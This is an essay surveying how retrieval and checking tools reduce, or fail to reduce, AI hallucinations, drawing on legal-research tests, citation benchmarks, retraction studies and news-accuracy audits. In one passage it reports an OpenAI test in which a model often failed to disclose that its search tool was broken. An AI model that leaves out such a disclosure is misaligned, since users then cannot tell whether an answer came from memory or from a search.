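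Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a fast, inexpensive Google model, answered 50.1% of the river questions correctly from its weights and 89.5% with ordinary retrieval. The system with the Oracle answered 89.1% correctly and gave no false answers to questions the graph could not answer. The Oracle never withheld a claim that the graph supported. On 595 questions about which philosophers influenced which, the system answered 89.0% correctly and again gave no false answers when the graph had no answer.

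A working checker could hardly score anything but zero here, because the same graph determines both which claims the Oracle lets through and which questions count as unanswerable. If the graph gives the wrong length for a river, the Oracle will let that wrong length through. A language model had filled in about 15% of the graph's attributes, which makes such errors more likely.

Reynolds argues that a check can correct errors only if it does not simply reproduce them. When Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, he was checking the model against itself. A knowledge graph is a much more independent check, but less so where a language model supplied its entries.

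Ackermann and Emanuilov ran each test only once, and they assumed the software extracts claims perfectly. The Oracle never tests a false claim that the software misses. They also report that the Oracle rejected only half of the claims that broke its rules, which is hard to reconcile with their other results.

Facts about rivers fit easily into three parts, as does the fact that a certain court decided a certain case. A graph of all federal decisions would have stopped the citation of *Varghese*. But a holding often depends on conditions and exceptions that would be hard to reduce to three parts. The Oracle also checks claims one at a time, so it may not be able to verify a conclusion that follows from several facts together.

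It also cannot handle ambiguous questions. The United States has two major Colorado Rivers, and the correct length of one is a wrong answer for someone asking about the other. In Floridi and colleagues' framework, an answer to an ambiguous question is safe only if it holds on every reading. A system could meet that standard by giving both lengths and identifying which river each belongs to, or by asking which river the user means.

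### Proof checkers

Mathematics allows a stricter check, because the rules of a formal system determine what follows from what. A proof checker is a program that applies those rules to a proof line by line. It accepts a line only if the line is an axiom or an assumption, or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. For example, it accepts "12 is even" if the earlier lines include "every multiple of 4 is even" and "12 is a multiple of 4". Whether the proof is valid does not depend on how a model found it, even if it did so by trial and error.

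A proof checker does not need a list of known truths, so it can accept a theorem that nobody has proved before, whereas the Licensing Oracle must withhold every claim that is missing from its graph. In Armendariz's main example, given the usual definition of addition, the checker would accept a proof that 73 + 37 is 110 and reject any supposed proof that it is 5.

Some systems extend this method to ordinary language. Ackermann and Emanuilov describe one called LINC, in which a language model translates sentences into formal logic and a theorem prover works out what follows. Suppose the premises are that a claim against an airline fails if the passenger sues after two years, and that Roberto Mata sued after two years. The prover would conclude that his claim fails. But if bankruptcy suspends the deadline and the translation omits this, the conclusion may be false even though the proof is valid.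 The prover cannot establish the date of the flight or the content of the treaty, so those premises need another kind of source.

Developers also use proof checkers during training, to reward valid proofs. This training may make a model's later proofs more reliable, but Reynolds points out that a checker corrects outputs only while it is running. If nobody runs it on a new proof, an error can go unnoticed.

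### The analogy with names

Armendariz explains retrieval by comparing it to another of Kripke's ideas. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke argued that a name refers to its bearer through a causal chain of earlier uses, not through a description that the bearer fits. He called names "rigid designators" because they pick out the same individual in every possible situation. "Gottlob Frege" still refers to Frege when we discuss what would have happened if he had never studied logic.

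According to Armendariz, the retrieved text of *Brown v. Board of Education* is linked to the real opinion in a similar way, and so "rigidly designates" it. The model then describes the text in a separate operation, using the same learned function that produces errors elsewhere. He concludes that retrieval largely eliminates invented sources but leaves the risk that the model will misdescribe real ones. He advises lawyers to trust the retrieved text and verify the model's description of it.

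The advice is sensible, but the analogy does not explain why it works. A name can refer to someone even if everything people say about him is false, whereas a copy of an opinion is useful only if it is accurate. If a publisher drops the word "not", the copy still has a causal link to the opinion but misstates the law. The model's description also has a causal link to the opinion, through the text in the model's input. The retrieved text is more trustworthy than the description because copying preserves the wording, while a paraphrase can change the meaning.

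A model's words may refer to things in the world even without retrieval. Mandelkern and Linzen compare Luke, who texts a friend that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to form the same sentence. Luke's message is about Peano because he learned the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano, while the ants' tracks are not about anyone. A model trained on the article Luke read may refer to Peano in the same way. If so, retrieval is not what connects its words to the world. Reference does not prevent mistakes either, since Luke's sentence is false precisely because "Peano" refers to Peano.

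Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have settled the matter. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that for Kripke each person who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. He adds that a word's history alone is too coarse to determine what it refers to. Oxygen has been present whenever people have used "water" for H₂O, yet "water" does not refer to oxygen. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and argue that a model's output has no meaning, because models lack the necessary intentions.

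If they are right, it is hard to see how ChatGPT's citation of *Varghese* could be false. Stone and Stojnić defend the everyday view that such output has its ordinary meaning, without attributing intentions to the model. They point out that people who fault a chatbot for inventing a source assume its output could have named a real one. Requiring intentions would not help Armendariz's analogy either, because search software has none, although the people who compiled the database did.

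An invented case raises a further puzzle, because its name refers to nothing and so it is unclear what a statement about the case is about. *Denotation Without Answerability*, a Substack essay by anotherpanacea, discusses *Matter of Bourguignon*, a nonexistent case that a lawyer cited in a brief. The essay favours Bertrand Russell's solution, in which a statement about the case includes the claim that the case exists. That claim is false, so the statement is false, and it doesn't have to be about a nonexistent object.

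The essay concludes that a model's sentences can often refer to the world, but that a model without tools has no independent way to check them against the world and correct them. This explains what retrieval adds better than the analogy with names does. A database of decisions lets the system check a citation, whichever theory of reference is right.

### The oracle theorem

*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues, presented at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, treats retrieval as an oracle, which in the theory of computation is an imaginary device that supplies answers a program could not compute for itself. The paper's "Oracle Escape Theorem" states that there is a ground truth on which every ordinary language model will hallucinate, but on which a model with an oracle never does. This seems to imply that outside sources can remove error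 completely.

Their proof defines the correct answer to a question s as whatever the oracle, O, returns:

truth(s) = {O(s)}

An ordinary model fails when it is asked about its own answer to that same question, because the oracle's reply is defined as a statement that the model's answer is wrong. As in the diagonal proof, the truth depends on what the model outputs. The model with an oracle passes every question to the oracle and outputs the reply unchanged, so its answers always match the truth.

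The error rate is zero because the oracle is right by definition, the model always consults it, and the model copies its reply exactly. A short program that passed questions to the oracle and returned its replies would do equally well. The theorem is correct, but it gives little reason to trust real retrieval, which can fail at each of these points. The source may be wrong or out of date. The search may return the wrong passage, or the model may answer without searching. Even with the right passage in its input, the model may change the meaning when it paraphrases.

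Small failures add up. Suppose the source is right 98% of the time, the search finds the right passage 95% of the time, and the model's answer matches that passage 97% of the time. If these failures are independent and any one of them makes the answer wrong, only about 90% of answers will be right.

Their own experiment did not eliminate errors either. They gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, a database of invented scientific facts, including the claim that "Aurorium" is a room-temperature superconductor. With retrieval, the model answered about 98.6% of questions correctly. When the researchers corrupted 15% of the data, it answered 76.5% correctly.

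They also built a version that used retrieval at first and then trained frequently requested facts into its weights. This version scored 92.3% with the corrupted data. For one fact they examined closely, the model attended much less to the retrieved text after this training. Relying on its weights probably helped it answer correctly where the database had become wrong. But such an answer is not grounded by Lee and colleagues' definition, and a user who looked up the corrupted entry would find that it contradicted the model.

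## How well retrieval works, and where it fails

Real search tools are much less dependable than an oracle, but they prevent many errors, especially on short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered 49% of SimpleQA questions correctly from its weights. Its thinking version has reached 95.1% with web search, according to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). SimpleQA itself has an estimated error rate of about 3%, which leaves little room for improvement.

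### The same model with and without search

Long answers with citations are much harder. Fan and colleagues assembled 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model read each answer and asked two follow-up questions. For all subjects except programming, the prompt required a citation for every factual claim.

Software then split the answers into single claims and looked up the cited sources, including PDFs. A claim failed if a language model judged that its source did not exist as cited or did not support it. Two people also labelled about 120 claims, and the model agreed with them 97% of the time on whether the source existed as cited and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so for those the researchers counted responses that used a nonexistent package or function.

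| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average failure rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by a little under a third for GPT-5.2. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases and Opus did slightly worse on programming.

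A true claim fails this test if the cited source does not support it, so these rates do not mean that a third of what the models wrote was false. The questions were also deliberately hard, and both models date from late 2025. Newer models make far fewer errors from memory and probably do better with search too, but we cannot work out how much better from closed-book scores.

Search also seems to narrow the gap between models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores from FACTS, a set of tests from Google. Answering from memory, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 30.6%. On the test that allows web search, they scored 83.8%, 77.7% and 73.2%. The two tests use different questions, so the difference between a model's two scores does not measure the effect of search. But the gap between the highest and lowest scores was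 46 points from memory and 11 points with search, as one would expect if search supplies facts that a model's weights lack.

Developers' documents more often compare one model with another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error. Astra made substantially fewer errors on them than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of search from other improvements. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy also told Fortune that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

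### A test of commercial legal research tools

Legal publishers have promised much better performance than these results suggest. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these promises in *Hallucination-Free?*, which appeared in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025.

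The researchers registered their 202 questions publicly before the test, so that nobody could accuse them of picking questions the tools would fail. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy concerned law that varies between courts or has changed. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

The researchers typed the questions into three products in spring 2024 and graded the responses by hand. They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support it. They counted a refusal, or a correct answer without the necessary citations, as incomplete. Another grader, using only the written criteria, gave the same final label to 85.4% of a sample of 48 responses.

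| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 18% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without any documents, so retrieval helped. But Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, had a low error rate mainly because it often gave incomplete answers. It searches only guidance written by the company's lawyers, not cases and statutes. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

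Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. Longer answers take more time to check and contain more statements that could be wrong, and one false statement is enough for the whole answer to count as a hallucination.

In its "hallucination-free" slogan, LexisNexis promised only that linked citations would lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could keep that promise by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question. They are right that a lawyer would not understand "hallucination-free" that way.

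The study doesn't estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that require real research. It also describes products from 2024. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the test, and anotherpanacea argues that legal tools have improved a great deal since then.

The legal part of *HalluHard* is a partial update that reuses many of the same questions and adds 50 new ones in the style of the California bar exam. With web search, about a third of the claims by GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 failed. This rate is not comparable with Westlaw's similar one, because Fan and colleagues counted single claims, whereas Magesh and colleagues counted whole responses, and a general-purpose model searching the open web has no access to a publisher's database. The newer result does show that these questions were still difficult for models released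 about a year and a half later.

### How small losses combine

Suppose that a collection of sound documents contains the answer to 95% of users' questions, that the search finds it for 90% of those, and that the model then states it faithfully 95% of the time. The share of questions that succeed is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

Out of 1,000 questions, about 812 get a right answer that the documents support. The collection lacks the answer to 50, the search misses it for 95, and the model misstates it for 43.

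The total number of wrong answers depends on how often the model declines the 145 questions for which it never receives the answer. If it always declines them, only the 43 misstated answers are wrong. If it always guesses and is right 40% of the time, it gives 58 more right answers and 87 more wrong ones, for a total of 130 wrong answers.

Declining to answer does not prevent the 43 misstatements, because the model had been given the answer in those cases. Perfect search would not prevent them either. It would let the model correctly answer about 90 of the 95 missed questions, but would slightly increase the number of misstatements.

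These percentages are invented, and in practice the stages are not independent. A question that is hard to search for may also have an answer that is hard to state.

### The right passage is not found

Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations that Magesh and colleagues found in Lexis+ AI, 34% of those in Ask Practical Law AI and 20% of those in Westlaw. Many hallucinations had more than one cause.

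In one example, they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It responded with *Luther v. Locke*, a real case from a federal court in Virginia that a different judge had decided. The order's vector was probably close to the question's because the plaintiff was named William Luther and the short order used the word "judge" nine times. The embedding search returned the nearest document even though nothing in the collection answered the question. A search for opinions by a judge with exactly that name would have returned nothing, which would have been more useful.

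A retrieval system can also rely on a source that has similar wording but a different meaning. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term.

In other cases, finding the right source requires some legal analysis first. One question described a plane crash and asked whether a court should grant the airline's motion to dismiss a wrongful death suit. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. A lawyer would have seen that the question was about negligence, even if it didn't use that word.

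A search that ranked passages perfectly by meaning would still have trouble with law, because similarity does not measure authority. A decision and the later decision that overruled it discuss the same point, often in the same terms, so their vectors are probably close together. Two states may have opposite rules that differ by a single word. Magesh and colleagues found that inapplicable sources contributed to between 23% and 38% of each tool's hallucinations. These sources came from the wrong court or jurisdiction, concerned the wrong statute, or were no longer good law. For example, Lexis+ AI answered a question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule with a case about deadlines in the tax court.

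A search can also find the right document without giving the model its contents. The models that Fan and colleagues tested could not open PDFs from the links their search tools returned, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. The model may then have only a paper's title and a few lines from a search result, which is enough to cite the paper but not to describe its findings.

### The passages do not contain the answer

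When a search fails to find the answer, the model still receives passages. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied what models do with passages that do not settle the question. They call a context sufficient if a reader could derive a plausible answer from it. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

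Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so software can do it while a system is running. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. The researchers then used the model to sort questions from three public collections. In one of them, Musique, which supplies 20 passages with each question, the model classified the passages as insufficient for 55% of the questions.

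Adding passages raised the models' accuracy but made them less likely to decline to answer. The share of questions declined fell from 84% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and only from 34% to 31% for GPT-4o. Joren and colleagues suggest that any added text may increase a model's confidence, whether or not it contains the answer. If so, a poor search can be worse than none when the model would otherwise have declined.

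Having the system decline whenever the passages are insufficient would also remove correct answers, since the models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. In others, the model combined the passages with facts from its weights. One question asked which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the series *Married... with Children*. The passages named the film's actresses but not their other roles, so a model that answered correctly had supplied the role from memory, and its answer was not fully grounded in the passages.

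Whether to allow such answers depends on their use. A person settling a bet would want the right answer wherever it came from, but a lawyer who needs a citation cannot use an answer that comes only from the model's weights.

Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence, and had the system decline to answer when the combined score was too low. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of correct answers among those given, by up to 10%. They also fine-tuned models on examples in which "I don't know" replaced the original answer. Those models often gave more correct answers, but still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

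The models in that study are at least two generations old, and newer ones seem much better at noticing when information is missing. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, which the analyst firm AIMultiple updated in August 2026, includes 204 questions about figures that do not appear in the target document. The inputs are very long, which makes it harder to establish that a figure is absent. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, never invented evidence for a figure. GPT-5.5 avoided doing so 98.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, but Claude Opus 4.8 only 81.4%.

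The large differences between models on this test show that inventing an answer is not a fixed response to missing evidence. The test doesn't show that the problem has gone away, though, because a missing figure is probably easier to notice than a passage that almost answers the question.

OpenAI tested a more extreme case, in which the search tool was broken. It gave each model a task that would normally require a search and checked whether the final message stated that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this disclosure ten times as often as Astra. The disclosure is as important to users as accuracy, because without it they can't tell whether an answer came from memory or a search.

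### When memory and text conflict

A retrieved passage may contradict what a model learned in training. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested this by giving small models five passages for each question and telling them to answer if the passages supported an answer and to abstain if not. In one condition, a plausible wrong answer replaced the right one in a passage. The models were supposed to notice and abstain, but, as the title indicates, instructions in the prompt were not enough to make them do so.

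The altered passage contains no sign of the change, so a model can detect it only by comparing the passage with the knowledge stored in its weights. Two of the five methods in the study made this comparison explicitly by also asking the model the question without any passages.

Lee and colleagues altered passages in much the same way in their study of grounding, but they gave a model credit for repeating the altered fact, so the same output is a success in their study and a failure in the other. Both standards are reasonable for different purposes. If a legislature changed a filing deadline last month, the model should follow the new text rather than the deadline it learned in training. If someone mistyped the deadline when copying the statute, the user would be better off with the model's memory. Training a model to handle one of these cases will make it worse at the other, unless it can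 also report that the passage and its memory disagree.

When the sources are sound, the main risk is that the model answers from memory instead of from the text. Ask Practical Law AI probably made this error in a test by Magesh and colleagues, who asked when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases. The tool described the standard as current law, although the Supreme Court abandoned it in 2022. All three articles the tool cited discuss the reversal, and one mentions the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title.

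The model behind the tool was probably trained on three decades of text that treated the standard as the law, and far less text about its end. Magesh and colleagues similarly suggest that a model trained on many statements of a general rule may apply it even when the retrieved text contains an exception that governs the case.

This explanation is hard to confirm from outside because the tools list the documents they retrieved but not which excerpts reached the model. If the excerpts left out the reversal, the search caused the error and the model had nothing to override.

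### The right passage is misdescribed

Sometimes the model has the right passage and still answers incorrectly. Joren and colleagues found that, on questions with sufficient context, the larger models were usually right, but when they failed, they tended to give a wrong answer instead of declining. Some failures occurred on questions that required combining several facts or doing arithmetic. In others the model was arguably right, because the benchmark's official answer disagreed with the source.

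Westlaw's tool had this problem more than the others. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations, even though the documents it retrieved often looked relevant. One of its answers was that the Supreme Court, in *Robers v. United States*, had counted collateral as a return of part of the money lent, when the Court held the opposite. Another was that a court had recognized players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the online game Second Life. That court was only describing an announcement by the company that runs the game.

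Lexis+ AI made similar mistakes. It described a Missouri law against unauthorized camping on state land as being in force, and cited the Missouri Supreme Court decision that had struck it down.

This kind of error is likely with judicial opinions because they contain many statements the court does not endorse. A judge may set out a party's argument before rejecting it, or quote a lower court's ruling before reversing it. A model can copy such a statement almost word for word and still misreport the decision. But the tools often read opinions correctly, and Lexis+ AI corrected a question that relied on an outdated version of a statute.

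Summarization is the simplest test of this stage, because the model receives the whole text and has nothing to search for. Vectara, a company that ranks models by how often their summaries contain unsupported statements, replaced its original set of documents because the leading models had become so good at it that their scores bunched together at the top. On the part of FACTS that supplies the documents, however, GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%. A good score for faithful summaries of one kind of document is therefore weak evidence about another kind, and it would be unwise to rely on it for a long contract or an appeal with several opinions.

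### Invented sources and unsupported claims

Armendariz holds that retrieval largely eliminates fabricated sources but that models still mischaracterize real ones. The results from *HalluHard* can test this directly because, for research questions, Fan and colleagues report separately how often the reference was wrong and how often the source failed to support the claim. Subtracting the bad references from all failed claims leaves those that cited a real source, with correct details, for something it does not support.

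| Model | Bad reference | Real source, unsupported claim | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the bad references from both models. Unsupported claims about real sources fell by half for Claude Opus 4.5 and hardly at all for GPT-5.2. For some of the remaining unsupported claims, the models may have cited a real source that does not support them where, without search, they would have invented one.

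The difference between the two models may have more to do with which sources they cited than with how well they described them. Claude cited encyclopedias much more often, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, and it frequently could not open their full text. An encyclopedia entry is easier to describe accurately, though a researcher might prefer a citation to the paper itself.

These errors are hard to spot. In one example, a model cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA for the claim that the benchmark's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The reference is correct and the claim sounds plausible, so a reader would have to open the paper to find out that it specifies the answers should not change over time.

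In the three subjects that required citations, failures became more common in later turns of a conversation. Each new answer is based on the whole conversation, including the model's earlier mistakes, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer appeared again later. In programming, failures became less common in later turns, probably because the follow-up questions became narrower.

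So Armendariz is broadly right that retrieval removes most invented sources and leaves many misdescribed ones, though "largely eliminated" slightly overstates the drop in invented sources. At a rate of 6% or 7%, a document with 30 references would have about two bad ones, although some of those would be real works with the wrong details. Commercial tools have also invented material. Westlaw's tool attributed a nonexistent paragraph to the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure, and Magesh and colleagues mention a 2024 report of Lexis+ AI citing cases decided in 2025.

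Ordinary software can catch most of the remaining errors by looking up every citation after the model has written its answer. A writer at anotherpanacea, for example, reports having tools that would catch a nonexistent case like *Matter of Bourguignon*.

Omitting a citation can also hide a bad source. Magesh and colleagues repeatedly saw Westlaw's tool state a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software adds citations after the text is written and suppresses any case that Westlaw has flagged as overruled. The reader then sees the rule but not the warning attached to the case.

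Armendariz also leaves out errors in the search itself. He writes that once a system retrieves its sources, "only the interpretive layer remains subject to divergence risk". But the search can return a real source that is the wrong one for the question, and the model can then describe it accurately. That answer would pass both of the checks he advises lawyers to make, which are that the source is real and that the model has described it accurately.

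Lexis+ AI gave an answer of this kind about abortion law. It based its account of the undue burden standard on *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court has overturned. But the standard in *Reynolds* came from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. A lawyer who looked up *Reynolds* would have found the standard there, and LexisNexis's citation service marked the case with a positive symbol.

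## Which sources count as verified

The positive symbol on *Reynolds* meant that no court had overturned the case, not that its abortion standard was still law. Armendariz's advice to rely on verified sources therefore depends on what someone has verified.

A source is verified if someone accountable has checked its content and keeps it current. Applying this definition means asking who checked the source, what they compared it with, when they checked it, and who has to correct any errors.

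| Source | Who checks it | Against what | How it stays current | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated case-law database | The publisher's legal editors | Court records and later decisions | Editors flag cases as new decisions affect them | The publisher |
| Index of peer-reviewed papers | Reviewers and journal editors, before publication | The manuscript and their own expertise | Journals issue retractions, which the index must pick up | The authors and the journal |
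| Wikipedia | Any volunteer | The sources an article cites | Someone happens to edit the page | Nobody in particular |
| Open web | Depends on the site; often nobody | Depends on the site | Depends on the site | The site's owner, if anyone can find out who that is |

Case-law databases do best on all four points. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) explains that LexisNexis, Westlaw and Bloomberg Law employ teams of legal editors to analyse how later decisions treat each case. Coloured flags mark cases that have lost authority. Peer review is a more limited check, because reviewers usually read a manuscript without repeating the experiments. Wikipedia's volunteers can correct a page within minutes, but nobody is required to. The open web includes both the Supreme Court's site and anonymous pages that copy one another, and a search tool may return passages from either.

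### Overruled cases, retracted papers and changed facts

A model can correctly read a court opinion that a later court overruled, or an old copy of a scientific paper that the journal has since withdrawn, and still mislead the user. Neither document contains notice of the change, so the model has to find it elsewhere.

*Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) lists 236 cases between 1789 and 2025 in which the US Supreme Court explicitly overruled itself, or about one a year. Reversals of lower courts are far more common. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites an estimate that higher courts later reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. The paper describes a search tool for public defenders, whose developers judged that searching all case law would be too unreliable without information about each case's status. They therefore used a smaller library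 of past briefs, internal documents and public directives, which includes alerts about overturned cases.

Models' weights contain little information about retractions. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers. Journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models missed 82% to 88% of the retractions. They often explained that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction, which was true but irrelevant. They very rarely labelled an unretracted paper as retracted, so a model without search is likely to treat almost every paper as sound.

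Web search should help, since retraction notices are public. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools in mid-2025, asking five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight of the papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are designed for researchers, did not do so for any paper. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of these tools search databases whose owners do not regularly add new retractions, which would explain why the research tools did worse than general chatbots. They could not confirm this, and 15 papers is a small sample.

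A tool can also avoid retracted papers by failing to find them. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three chatbots on 93 questions, each drawn from a retracted paper on stem cells. ChatGPT based its answer on retracted papers in 74 cases, Grok 3 in 53, and DeepSeek in one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying which paper a question came from, so DeepSeek may have missed the papers rather than rejected them as unsound.

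Wikipedia editors are slow to correct citations of retracted papers. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,181 such citations in the English edition. Of these, 28.4% mentioned the retraction from the start. Editors had added another 51.5% before the retraction and 20.1% after it without a warning. The citations that needed correcting stayed that way for a median of 3.68 years. They are a tiny share of the references in English Wikipedia, which cites about 1.6 million papers, but readers have no easy way to tell which references are affected.

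Editors corrected citations sooner when a program called RetractionBot had flagged them. But the bot puts its warning in the reference list, and the claim in the article stays the same until a person edits it.

Software can find many outdated sources without a language model. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes a checker that looks up each cited clause in a register and raises an alarm if the register marks the clause as wholly or partly superseded on the relevant date. Every alarm, right or wrong, comes from a register entry, so someone still has to keep the register accurate.

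Most everyday facts have no such register. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, includes answers to the question "Who is the Pope?" from late May 2025, about five weeks after Pope Francis died. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis, and Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death. When asked about bird flu, Copilot reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. The BBC is an answerable publisher, but nobody expects it to update a news report almost 20 years old.

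### False claims from the web

For the EBU study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded 2,709 answers by free versions of four assistants, in 14 languages. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, though not always a false statement. The most common fault was poor sourcing, in 31% of answers, while 20% had significant problems with accuracy, including misquotation. Gemini raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with about 34% for the other three assistants combined. In the BBC's part of the study, the share of answers with significant problems across all four assistants fell from 51% to 37% in about six months.

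Even when the publisher is respectable, whether a source is good enough depends on the particular item and the claim it has to support. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a satirical Radio France segment and presented its jokes as fact.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tests chatbots on false claims spreading online. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims in 35% of responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, a change NewsGuard links to the introduction of web search.

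Part of the increase comes from chatbots answering more often. Among the prompts they answered, the share of responses with a false claim rose from about 26% to 35%, a smaller increase than in the headline figure. The share of all prompts that they answered without repeating the false claim also rose, from 51% to 65%.

These rates do not measure everyday reliability, because some of the prompts assume that the false claim is true and others try to get around a chatbot's safeguards (Axios, *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, 2025). The results may also depend on which claims NewsGuard picks, since it used only ten in January 2026. August 2025 may have been an unusually bad month, as the rate was 28% in June 2025 (NewsGuard, *AI False Claims Monitor*) and slightly over 28% in January 2026 (NewsGuard, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026).

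In a more recent test, reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about false stories that Russia, China and Iran had promoted. The chatbots corrected the story about three-quarters of the time. NPR also checked ordinary search engines, and counted a failure when the only relevant results on the first page repeated the falsehood. By this standard, chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often. A chatbot can therefore be more reliable than the pages it searches, at least when some of those pages contradict the false story.

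In one of the failures, Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video that impersonated the magazine. A user who checked only whether *Le Point* was reliable, and not whether it had published the story, would have been misled.

Corrections do not always help either. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got false answers from several models both before and after it wrote about the claims.

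Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on that day's BBC reporting in six languages. The best answered more than 90% correctly. About a third of the errors came from using a source on the same topic that gave different facts. For example, a BBC article in Hindi reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but one chatbot answered 10% after finding an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%. The test counted this answer as wrong because the question came from the BBC article, but did not establish which figure is right. The chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any other source, so Wikipedia's slow corrections could affect their users too.

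### Invented references and generated text

Some sources contain earlier mistakes by language models. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in databases of published work. They measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen since ChatGPT appeared, because some references had always failed to match due to software errors or gaps in the databases. They estimate that by August 2025, 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed papers, were invented by language models, as were 1.91% on SSRN, the repository where Armendariz posted his white paper. They also estimate that the four collections they studied gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

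Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published journal versions.

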